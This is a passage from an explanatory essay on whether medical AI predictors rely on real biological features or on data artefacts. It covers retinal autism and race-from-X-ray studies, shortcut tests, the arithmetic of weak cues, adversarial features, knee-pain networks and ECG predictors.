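The team then blacked out the parts of each photograph that its heat maps rated least important. The AUC barely changed even with 95% of those areas gone, and what remained was around the optic disc. Kim and colleagues inferred that the disc is crucial for telling the groups apart, and cited earlier studies that found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in autistic people's retinas. But a difference in colour or compression would also be present at the disc, so a small patch could be enough to detect it.

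On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks' average uncertainty was 0.01 on the test photographs and 0.8 on photographs of unrelated eye diseases from a public collection. A network that had learned to recognise the hospital's photographic sessions would show the same pattern, because only the test photographs came from those sessions.

The team's weaker results on symptom severity may be the most informative. They also trained networks to separate autistic children with severe symptoms from those with milder ones. Both groups came from the same recruitment, so the networks could not rely on differences between the 2022 photographs and the archived ones. The AUC fell to 0.74 when a trained examiner judged severity, and to 0.44, no better than guessing, when severity was rated on a questionnaire that caregivers usually complete. Kim and colleagues suggest that the examiner's scores are more accurate.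 Severity is also harder to predict, and there were fewer photographs to learn from. Still, such a drop is what one would expect if the earlier perfect score came mainly from how the photographs were taken.

The paper lists its use of a single hospital as a limitation, but adds that this controlled for variation in photographic settings. It would do so only if the hospital had photographed both groups in the same way. Earlier studies of COVID-19 had this problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that networks owed most of their performance to shortcuts, partly because researchers had combined training data from separate collections of positive and negative X-rays, which it calls "near worst-case confounding".

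An AUC of 1.00 from photographs collected in this way is very little evidence that the retina differs in autism, though it may well differ. New photographs of both groups, taken on one camera in the same weeks, would be a better test.

### Race in medical images

Race prediction is a harder case for the artefact view, because the researchers who reported it looked for artefacts and could not find one that explained it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal category and warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. They report that radiologists widely assumed it was almost impossible to recognise a patient's race from a medical image.

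The networks performed very well in external validation, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The team then tested possible explanations by measuring how well each factor predicted race without the image. For some factors, the team also tested whether the network still worked when it could not use that factor.

| Possible explanation | AUC for race from the factor alone | AUC from the image |
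| --- | --- | --- |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body mass index |
| Breast density | 0.54, or 0.61 with age added | 0.81 on mammograms |
| Diagnosed disease | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.91 to 0.95 among patients with nothing abnormal on the X-ray |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 | above 0.95 |
| Dense, bright bone | not tested in this way | 0.95 to 0.96 for Black patients with the bone density information removed |

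The second column of figures is more convincing. If disease explained the result, the network should have had difficulty with patients who had no visible disease, but it had little. The team also found no appreciable difference in performance between age groups or between men and women, and recognising a patient's sex cannot help the network when all the patients are women.

Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images. When they filtered out the broad shapes and left the fine detail, the networks still worked on pictures in which people could not make out any anatomy. When they filtered out the fine detail instead, the networks worked until the damage was severe. The AUC stayed above 0.95 on X-rays shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did slightly better than guessing.

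Some changes to the images weakened the signal more than others, though the paper's abstract can give the impression that it held up equally well under all of them. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. Covering the areas highlighted by saliency maps also lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher.

The team divided chest X-rays into a grid of nine squares, and in most cases the networks identified race nearly as well from a single square as from the whole image. They did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, and best with both. The information about race was not confined to one corner of the image, as it would be if the networks were reading a label there.

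A signal found everywhere in the body may not be biological. In the autism photographs, for example, such a signal could come from exposure or image processing, which also affect every part of a picture.

Gichoya and colleagues offered some evidence against this view. Average brightness at the levels typical of different tissues predicted race no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), so the networks were not simply relying on how light or dark the images were. Networks trained on images from one type of machine, or from one hospital site, could still predict race. On a set of chest X-rays whose appearance had been changed by re-digitising, the networks did worse but still beat chance. The researchers add that in two of the main collections, all patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

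The word "presumably" matters a good deal here, because two patients in the same department can have different kinds of X-ray. If sicker patients are more likely to have portable X-rays, as the StylEx panel suspected, similar differences in X-ray type could correlate with race wherever the groups differed in how ill they were or how they came to the hospital. Results from one machine make this explanation less likely, but the settings on that machine could still have differed.

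### How much of the race signal researchers can explain

The results for heart ultrasound are very different. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 99,909 ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them on other Stanford patients and on patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

| Fact predicted | Other Stanford patients | Cedars-Sinai patients |
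| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | AUC 0.93 | AUC 0.85 |
| Age | average error 7.40 years | average error 9.29 years |
| Black, against the rest | AUC 0.74 | AUC 0.71 |
| Asian, against the rest | AUC 0.73 | AUC 0.66 |
| White, against the rest | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.63 |

Duffy and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that age and sex carry over between hospitals and race does not. The AUC for sex fell by 0.08, as much as for any of the race predictions and more than for the prediction for Black patients. Race was already hard to predict at Stanford, and most of what little signal there was carried over.

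Their next experiment shows how a confounder can produce a prediction of race. They built training sets in which, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women, and varied the imbalance from none to complete. They did the same with age. Across these tests, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the extreme, the network's predictions of race were in effect predictions of sex or age. When they reversed the experiment, using race as the confounder in predicting sex or age, the imbalance made little difference, which suggests that race added almost nothing the network could use.

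This shows the effect a large imbalance could have, but the real imbalances were much smaller. In the Cedars-Sinai data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men. Matching the groups by sex lowered the AUC for identifying White patients from 0.59 to 0.57. Other illnesses, such as high blood pressure and kidney disease, are a more plausible explanation, since many of them visibly change the heart. A simple statistical model given only these diagnoses separated White patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai video network did.

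The same explanation accounts for only a small part of the result for chest X-rays. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used two of the collections that Gichoya and colleagues had used, with the same patients, and found that the racial groups differed in age and sex. In one collection, MIMIC-CXR, women accounted for 60% of the X-rays of Black patients and 43% of those of White patients. By the formula above, a network that recognised sex perfectly and used no other information would separate these two groups with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.43)/2, or 0.585. In the other, CheXpert, Black patients were on average about eight years younger than White patients, which would help a little more. Neither difference would produce an AUC close to 0.95.

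Age, sex, disease and body build together reached an AUC of 0.65, and the X-ray networks exceeded 0.95. Ludwig and Mullainathan's way of dividing up an AUC therefore gives a rough upper limit of (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or a third, on the share of the predictable signal that these known factors could account for. This limit is generous, because the networks did about as well within single age groups and among patients without disease.

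More conspicuous bones, which the StylEx panel left open as a possible explanation, cannot be essential, because networks performed almost as well after Gichoya and colleagues removed the bone density information. Glocker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the mechanism was "yet to be uncovered", and the later papers on shortcuts still accept that networks can recover race but do not settle how they do it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from 2026, simply lists demographic traits among the features with no direct clinical relevance that networks encode.

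Gichoya and colleagues also cite a conflicting study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which the AUC for race was only 0.66 among 1,296 patients at one institution. Jabbour's team had trained most of the network on the large public collections and then adjusted only its final layers to their own patients. Gichoya and colleagues think this explains the weaker result but did not have the data to check.

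Most of the race signal in X-rays remains unexplained. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out the obvious confounders as its main cause, which the autism study did not do for its own result. But they have not shown that the signal is biological, nor have proponents of the artefact view shown that hospitals introduced it.

### Detecting something without using it

One weakness of the artefact view is that a network's ability to recognise the clinic, the year or the patient's race does not show that a network trained to find a disease uses that information. The Dartmouth researchers make this point about their own examples, which they say establish only "potential".

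Glocker and colleagues explain why a network can encode information without using it to make its predictions. A network's second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Gichoya and colleagues had taken a network trained to detect disease, kept every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that disease networks are at risk of using it.

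But the new layer has its own weights. Suppose the second-to-last layer produces two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the disease score is *a* + *b* while the race score is *a* − *b*. Both scores use both numbers, but if *a* rises by one and *b* falls by one, the race score rises by two and the disease score stays the same. Anyone could predict race from this network's two numbers, though race would have no effect on the diagnosis. In other networks, the two scores could be so closely related that nobody could separate them. Swapping the last layer cannot distinguish these cases, so Glocker and colleagues combine it with other checks, such as testing the network on groups rebalanced for age, race and disease frequency.

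When a predictor relies on unnamed features, a critic who attributes its score to a shortcut has to show that the score falls when the shortcut is removed, or at least that the shortcut is strong enough to produce that score.

### Tests that separate an artefact from biology

A negative control is a label that the image should not be able to predict. Beer was one, and Google's team used self-reported happiness as another after finding that the images could predict sex. If the same network, trained on the same images, can predict the negative control with an AUC of 0.73, then the collection's quirks can produce an AUC of roughly 0.73, and a result of that size for a disease means little. However, the control has to be tied to the same quirks as the disease label, so happiness would be a poor choice for the autism study. It would be better to test whether a network could tell older photographs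 from newer ones using only the pictures of the comparison children.

Matched acquisition is more direct than adjusting for known factors. Researchers photograph both groups on the same machines, with the same settings, over the same period, and process the files identically. This removes differences that come from equipment, including those nobody has thought of and so could not adjust for. It does not remove differences between the patients themselves, so if one group is older, the images will still show the age difference.

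Another approach is to cover the part of the image where the disease should be. If the network's score stays high, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, used this test and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It found no sign of a shortcut when networks detected the eye disease glaucoma from photographs of the retina, but it warns that a network could be using the wrong feature within the right region. The test is harder to apply to predictions of sex or race, because nobody knows which region ought to matter.

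External validation is the most familiar test, and it catches shortcuts peculiar to one hospital. A network that relies on the shape of one clinic's side marker will fail where the marker looks different. But *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that some shortcuts appear in both the original and the outside data, so a network can pass while relying on them. Doctors in every hospital treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network could detect the drain instead of the collapse and still pass. If hospitals generally use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable X-rays will also seem to recognise severe illness in the outside data. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own study, where the same make and model of ultrasound machine predominated at both hospitals.

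A predictor can also fail external validation when the features it relies on are real. Korot and colleagues' network for predicting sex from retinal images lost accuracy at Moorfields mainly on patients with disease at the fovea, and that disease could obscure a real sex difference as easily as it could disrupt an artefact.

Shared shortcuts may become harder to catch as more hospitals adapt the same foundation models, which are large networks that a developer trains on broad data and others adjust to particular tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut learned during the developer's training can spread to many of those tasks. Two predictors built at different hospitals could then agree because they started from the same network.

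Accuracy in predicting sex from retinal photographs held up on healthy eyes in the Moorfields test, so a quirk of one camera is an unlikely explanation. The test is much weaker evidence against the suggestion about mascara, because women in London wear eye make-up too. Photographing the same women with and without mascara would settle that question.

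## The view that the features are real but have no short description

If someone photographed the same women with and without mascara and the network's scores stayed the same, the signal could be biological. It could still be impossible to describe in a sentence if, as Peng guessed, the network adds up a great many slight differences.

### Adding up weak cues

Each small difference between the sexes is a cue. If a network adds up *n* independent cues, each averaging *d* standard deviations higher in men than in women, the average totals for men and women differ by *nd*. Independent means that among people of the same sex, one cue's value gives no information about another's. Random variation in the total grows more slowly, with a standard deviation of only √*n*, because a high value on one cue often cancels a low value on another. The total therefore separates the sexes by *nd*/√*n*, or *d*√*n*,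 standard deviations.

To turn this into an AUC, pick a random man and a random woman and subtract her total from his. If the totals follow a bell curve, the difference averages *d*√*n* and has a standard deviation of √2, because both people vary. The AUC is the chance that the difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(*d*√*n*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

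A single cue with *d* = 0.1 has an AUC of about 0.53. A researcher who already knew what to measure would need about 1,600 men and 1,600 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But about 700 such cues together reach an AUC of 0.97, the same as Google's network.

Correlation between the cues limits how large the separation can get. If every pair of cues has a correlation of ρ among people of the same sex, the separation is *d*√*n*/√(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which approaches *d*/√ρ as *n* grows.

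| Number of cues, each with *d* = 0.1 | AUC if independent | AUC if every pair has a correlation of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 700 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | almost 1 | 0.76 |

For cues this weak to reach 0.97 by simple addition, the correlation between them, ρ, has to be below about 0.0014. That is hard to achieve for cues in the same eye, which all depend on things like the eye's size and the camera's focus. A network can remove some of the correlation by correcting for shared causes it can measure, such as blur that lowers every cue. Correlation may also make naming easier, because if hundreds of cues differ between the sexes only because eye size does, "eye size" could replace the list.

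Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues published a similar derivation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In their example, each cue averages η in one group and −η in the other, and the average of *n* independent cues classifies more than 99% of cases correctly once η reaches 3/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 900 cues. They also trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits and found that ordinary training gave weight even to features only weakly related to the answer. So training can pick up cues like these, though nobody has shown that the retinal network works this way.

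Gichoya and colleagues found that one square out of nine from a chest X-ray usually predicted race nearly as well as the whole image, which fits this view badly, at least in its simplest form. If independent cues spread evenly over the image had a combined AUC of 0.95, a ninth of them would reach only about 0.71. The squares must contain much the same information, although each could still contain many cues.

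### Accurate models that rely on different features

If there were 700 equal cues, one network could learn 350 of them and another network the other 350. Each would have an AUC of about 0.91, but they would share no features. Which features "the model" uses would then depend on which network was examined.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested how far accurate models agree. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. For each of six existing image networks, they trained a small add-on ten times to predict the average rating, leaving the network itself unchanged. The best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the ratings. Noise in the ratings limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.82.

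Some models with similar scores were using different information. People tend to rate sharp, well-made pictures as more real, so a model can predict the ratings fairly well by judging picture quality. Two networks from the VGG family had correlations of 0.54 and 0.56 with the ratings, but these fell to 0.01 and 0.03 once the researchers removed the effect of quality. EfficientNetB3 started slightly lower, at 0.50, but still had a correlation of 0.20 after the same adjustment.

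Re Depaolini and Hasson also compared heat maps. With one common method, maps from repeated training of the same network had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99, while maps from different networks agreed much less. With a method that covers up small patches of the picture, average agreement between networks was near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. They conclude that such explanations are weak evidence about the cues people use.

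Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment is a reason to be cautious about the heat maps. The agreement within each network is also partly a result of the experiment's design, since only the add-on changed. The quality result is better evidence that similar accuracy can come from different features, because it does not depend on the maps.

Someone could also name the feature that the VGG models tracked, which was picture quality. Models that use different features may still be responding to the same underlying thing, just as one person might judge age from hair and another from skin. Non-uniqueness means that a description of one model may not fit another, but it doesn't mean that no description exists.

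### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

A classifier that relies on many weak cues can fail when each cue changes slightly. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, shifting every cue by 2η towards the wrong group reduces the classifier's accuracy to below 1%. With 900 cues, each shift is only 0.2 standard deviations. Real image networks have a similar weakness. A change too faint for people to notice can make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

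Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes to pictures exploit real patterns, which they call non-robust features. These patterns predict the label well in ordinary pictures, but tiny changes can reverse them, and people cannot make sense of them.

Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from these patterns alone. They altered pictures until a trained network mislabelled them. For example, the network might classify a picture as a cat even though it still looked like a dog to a person. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a second network only on pictures altered and labelled this way. The labels would look wrong to a person, but the second network classified unaltered pictures well. In another experiment, the team built training pictures without the non-robust features. Networks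 trained on these were harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of visible features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version of the experiment that assigned the new labels at random. In the other version, visible features pointed consistently to the wrong label, and the second network still learned, which is hard to explain by such traces. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and contain nothing another network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial examples contain learnable features and others do not, and treats the latter as blind spots of one particular trained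 model.

Researchers also disagree about whether the patterns are as meaningless as they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as resembling noise. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns entangled with visible features, and so easier to interpret than they seem. It suggests that others may be artefacts of the dataset.

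These experiments used standard image collections rather than retinal images or X-rays. They make it plausible that a medical predictor could rely on patterns people do not perceive, but they do not show that any particular predictor does.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks what science should do with such patterns. People may miss them because human eyesight is not sharp enough or because the mind cannot grasp a pattern spread across a whole image, but neither is a reason to think the patterns unreal. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see differences in plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea that evolution shaped which features strike people as natural. On this view, there is no reason to expect every scientifically useful pattern to stand out.

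Buckner's other possibility is that the network itself creates the patterns as it processes the data, unlike the artefacts in the beer and autism studies, which came from data collection. Such an artefact can mislead people until they understand where it comes from, and then it can become useful. Buckner compares it to the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as it passes. Someone who did not understand the effect would draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but forecasters use it to measure the speed of approaching weather.

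To tell the two apart, Buckner suggests training many different kinds of model on the same data and seeing which features recur. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, which is evidence for a real pattern. The weak agreement between the heat maps in Re Depaolini and Hasson is evidence against one, as far as those maps can be trusted. Every model trained on a hospital's images could learn that hospital's quirks, though, so recurrence would not rule them out.

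### What a network saw in painful knees

Knee pain is a useful medical case because doctors already had a grading system to compare with the network. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale from 0 to 4, using signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint. Many patients with low grades are in severe pain, and Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade.

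In 2021, Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Mullainathan, reported training a network to predict the patient's own pain score instead of the radiologist's grade. They trained it on 25,049 X-ray observations and tested it on 11,320 from other patients. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, but the radiologist's grade explained even less, 10%. The racial gap in pain was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, with Black patients reporting worse pain. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1, a fall of 43% from the unadjusted gap.

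The network used more than the signs that radiologists record. The grade and 18 other recorded features explained 73% of the variation in its score, but adjusting for them left the link between the score and pain unchanged. However, radiologists had not scored most of those features in patients who never developed visible osteoarthritis, and the team counted the unscored features as absent. Some of what the network detected in those knees could therefore be ordinary signs that nobody had recorded.

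The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection the Dartmouth team used to predict beer drinking, so a shortcut is a serious concern. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. On average, the network explained 13% of the variation in pain, still more than the 10% explained by the grade. Its link with pain weakened somewhat but remained after adjustment for site, visit, age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. These checks give much better protection against shortcuts than the autism study had, but they do not exclude a quirk common to all five sites.

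The team could not identify which features the network used, and nobody appears to have done so since. In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, an outside expert named Nelson suggested that the network might be detecting places where bone is starting to harden just beneath the cartilage. Hardened bone was already among the recorded features, so the network would have to be detecting hardening too early or too slight for radiologists to score.

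In *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) looked for soft-tissue damage, which an X-ray does not show directly. From X-rays that radiologists had graded 0 or 1, their network predicted cartilage damage visible on an MRI scan with an AUC of 0.73, and damage to the meniscus, the knee's shock absorber, with an AUC of 0.72. A network that predicts pain could be detecting the same damage. But these X-rays came from the same collection in which predictions of beer drinking also reached 0.73. Pierson and colleagues had also found that, in patients with MRI scans, their network explained more of the variation in pain (20%) than MRI and X-ray findings combined (16%). Soft-tissue damage, at least as Pierson and colleagues summarised it, is therefore unlikely to fully explain their network's predictions.

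Nobody has shown that the knee network's unnamed features are impossible to name. Researchers could morph the X-rays, as Lang and colleagues did with chest images, and ask radiologists what changes.

### Inventing a new name

The best reply to the third view is that scientists often describe diffuse patterns by inventing a quantity, so a pattern with no short description now may have one later. Nobody could list the motions of all the molecules in a cup of tea, but temperature summarises what matters about them for many purposes, and anyone with a thermometer can measure it. Tsipras and colleagues do something similar on a small scale when they treat the average of their weak cues as a single "meta-feature".

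However, "retinal maleness" would fail the test of a name if it meant only the network's output. Temperature passes because different instruments agree on it and because it helps to predict things other than their readings, such as whether ice will melt. It also helps that physicists can describe temperature without a separate weight for every molecule. A sum of 700 retinal cues, each with its own weight, might have no description shorter than the full list of weights.

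How quickly accuracy rises as people name features could help show which possibility is right. The two features Ludwig and Mullainathan named in mugshots predicted judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.553, against 0.625 for the network. By the formula above, if further features were equally strong and independent, about eleven in all would match the network, and a list of eleven is short enough to use. The first features people notice are probably the strongest, so the real number is likely to be higher. If dozens of named features still left most of the gap, as 700 equal cues would, the third view would be much more plausible. A gap alone would not settle the question, because a named marker of sudden cardiac death also leaves part of its model unexplained.

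Another test is to compare how separately built networks rank individuals. If networks of different designs, trained at different hospitals, ranked the same men in a similar order from most to least typically male, they would seem to be measuring one quantity. Researchers could then look for something that varies with it, such as a hormone level or the thickness of a layer of the retina. If the networks classified the same people as male but ranked the men quite differently, there might be no single quantity to find.

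The strong claim, that no short description is possible, is much harder to establish. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every dataset, so a long search that failed would make the claim more plausible without proving it.

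## The view that a tested predictor needs no named features: the electrocardiogram

People who hold the testing view argue that doctors can use a predictor before such a search ends, just as they have often used treatments before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods without a settled account of why it works. Doctors trust these drugs because of the results in patients who took them.

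Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they thought cutting out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers expected to protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most start with a plausible explanation of why they should work.

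So when doctors poorly understand the causes of a disease, a good test gives better evidence that a predictor is reliable than a good explanation does. Defenders of this view add that a doctor's own judgement is also hard to inspect. A doctor who lowers a dose for a frail patient may be unable to say exactly why, and nobody can test that doctor's judgement on 10,000 stored cases to see how often it is right.

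Defenders of this view think a predictor needs more than a high AUC. They want developers to specify the task, test the predictor on data from several places, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar case in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, in an article that Oakden-Rayner included in the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2022). They mainly criticize explanations of single decisions, such as a heat map of one patient's X-ray. People who see a bright area on the map tend to assume that the network used the same feature they would have used there. Ghassemi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

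They do think explanations help developers who look at many cases at once. For example, heat maps showed that a skin cancer network was responding to ink marks made by surgeons. But they go too far when they list the knee pain network as a case where heat maps identified new features, since Pierson's team could not say what its features were.

### The case for understanding the predictor

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explanations added after a model is built are unreliable. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases. But Rudin concludes that developers should instead build models people can understand.

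Rudin argues that a model people can read need not be less accurate, though many assume it would be. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

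These examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as age or the number of past arrests. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, though she thinks developers can make those models more understandable too. Her argument is therefore weaker for predictors that work from pixels or voltages, where nobody has listed the meaningful facts in advance.

Rudin also points out that people have to combine a model's score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this. Similarly, a doctor who can't tell whether an unexplained heart score already reflects a patient's high blood pressure may count it twice.

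Other critics call unexplained answers "intellectual debt" because people use them now and put off understanding them. This is often reasonable for one drug or one predictor, but the risk grows as they accumulate. Ten drugs can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred drugs in 4,950. If researchers don't know how the drugs work, they can find the harmful combinations only by testing them or by waiting for patients to get hurt. Predictors can also interact if hospitals feed the output of one into another.

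Both sides can cite a well-known pneumonia study. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide which patients to send home would have endangered those with asthma.

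Defenders of testing reply that predicting deaths under current care is a different task from deciding who needs care, and that nobody had tested the model for the second task. That is correct, but the researchers spotted the problem because they could read a simpler model trained on the same data. A trial that sent patients home would also have revealed it, but some of those patients would have died.

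### What an electrocardiogram records

The electrocardiogram (ECG) is a good example for this dispute because researchers have tested ECG predictors with unnamed features in randomised trials. For a standard 12-lead ECG, a technician attaches ten electrodes to the patient's limbs and chest. The machine usually records for ten seconds and combines the electrodes' signals into twelve voltage traces, called leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles.

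On an electrocardiogram, each normal heartbeat begins with a small bump called the P wave, as the two upper chambers activate. A tall spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers activate, and then a broader bump, the T wave, as they recover. A cardiologist checks the rate and rhythm and measures intervals such as the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the spike, and the QT interval, from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave. The shapes can also reveal a heart attack, thickened muscle or too much potassium in the blood.

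A ten-second electrocardiogram sampled 500 times a second contains 60,000 numbers across its twelve leads. Older programs first reduced these to the measurements cardiologists use, so they could not find anything those measurements left out. Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* that a neural network takes in the voltages themselves. It applies small filters along each lead and across several leads, and training determines which patterns the filters detect.

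### Hidden heart disease, age and sex

In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, published three studies of what such networks can predict.

| Fact predicted | Patients | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak pumping | 44,959 for training, 52,870 for testing | AUC 0.93 |
| Atrial fibrillation, from an ECG with a normal rhythm | 126,526 for training | AUC 0.87 |
| Sex | 499,727 for training, 275,056 for testing | AUC 0.97 |
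| Age | the same patients as for sex | average error 6.9 years |

The first study concerns the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's lower left chamber pumps out with each beat. Doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) paired ECGs with these scans and trained a network to identify patients whose ejection fraction was 35% or lower. It flagged 86.3% of them and cleared 85.7% of the other patients.

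These figures suit a screening test better than a diagnostic one. If 30 of every 1,000 people screened had weak pumping, the network would flag about 26 of them and about 139 of the other 970. Only about one in six flagged people would have the condition, and doctors would need echocardiograms to identify them.

Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. Among patients whose hearts pumped adequately, those the network flagged later developed weak pumping at about four times the rate of the others. Paul Friedman, the study's senior author, told Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2019) that the network was "presumably" detecting subtle changes that come before the muscle weakens. It could also have been detecting a cause of later weakness, such as long-standing high blood pressure.

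Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that can cause strokes. It often comes and goes, so a ten-second recording can easily miss it. The Mayo team used ECGs with a normal rhythm and counted a patient as positive if another ECG showed atrial fibrillation within the next 31 days. The network correctly identified 79.0% of the positive patients and 79.5% of the rest.

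Siontis and colleagues, who include members of that team, write that they do not know which features the network uses. They expect that it uses a mixture of known warning signs, such as the height of the P wave, and others that nobody has identified. In 2022, Noseworthy and colleagues tested the network's predictions by giving 1,003 patients portable heart monitors for about three weeks. The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of the patients the network had rated high-risk and 1.6% of those it had rated low-risk. So the network could identify people with an undiagnosed condition that a standard test could then confirm.

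One patient's case shows how much a network's score can differ from a cardiologist's reading of an ECG. A 21-year-old woman had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle, and her ECG was only modestly abnormal. Another Mayo network estimated a 72.6% probability that she had the disease. After surgeons removed some of the excess muscle, her ECG looked much more abnormal, but the network's estimate fell to 2.5%. If the network simply counted visible abnormalities, its estimate would have risen. She is only one patient, though, and surgery changes an ECG in ways unrelated to muscle thickness.

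### Predicting death from normal-looking tracings

In 2020, Sushravya Raghunath and colleagues at Geisinger, another American health system, trained a network to predict whether a patient would die of any cause within a year of an ECG, using 1,169,662 recordings from 253,397 patients. It reached an AUC of 0.88 on other patients. Among 45,285 patients whose ECGs a doctor had read as normal, the AUC was still 0.85.

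In a blinded test, the team then showed three cardiologists pairs of normal-looking ECGs, one from a patient who had died within a year and one from a patient who had not, and asked them to pick the patient who had died. The cardiologists did little better than guessing, and studying 240 pairs with the answers marked did not help them much.

The pairs came from cases that the network had classified correctly, so the test measured whether cardiologists could see what the network had detected and could not fairly compare their accuracy with the network's. For the most part, the cardiologists couldn't see it, though they may have needed more practice or a hint about where to look.

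Patients die of cancer, infections and accidents as well as heart disease, and an ECG can reflect age, frailty, medication or whatever brought the patient to hospital. A network could therefore be good at predicting death from any cause by combining many ordinary facts about a patient's health, without relying on any single undiscovered sign of heart disease.

### An ECG older than its owner

Researchers have found a use for the age network's mistakes. They subtract a person's real age from the age the network estimates from the ECG. If the network estimates an age of 62 for a 50-year-old, the gap is 12 years.

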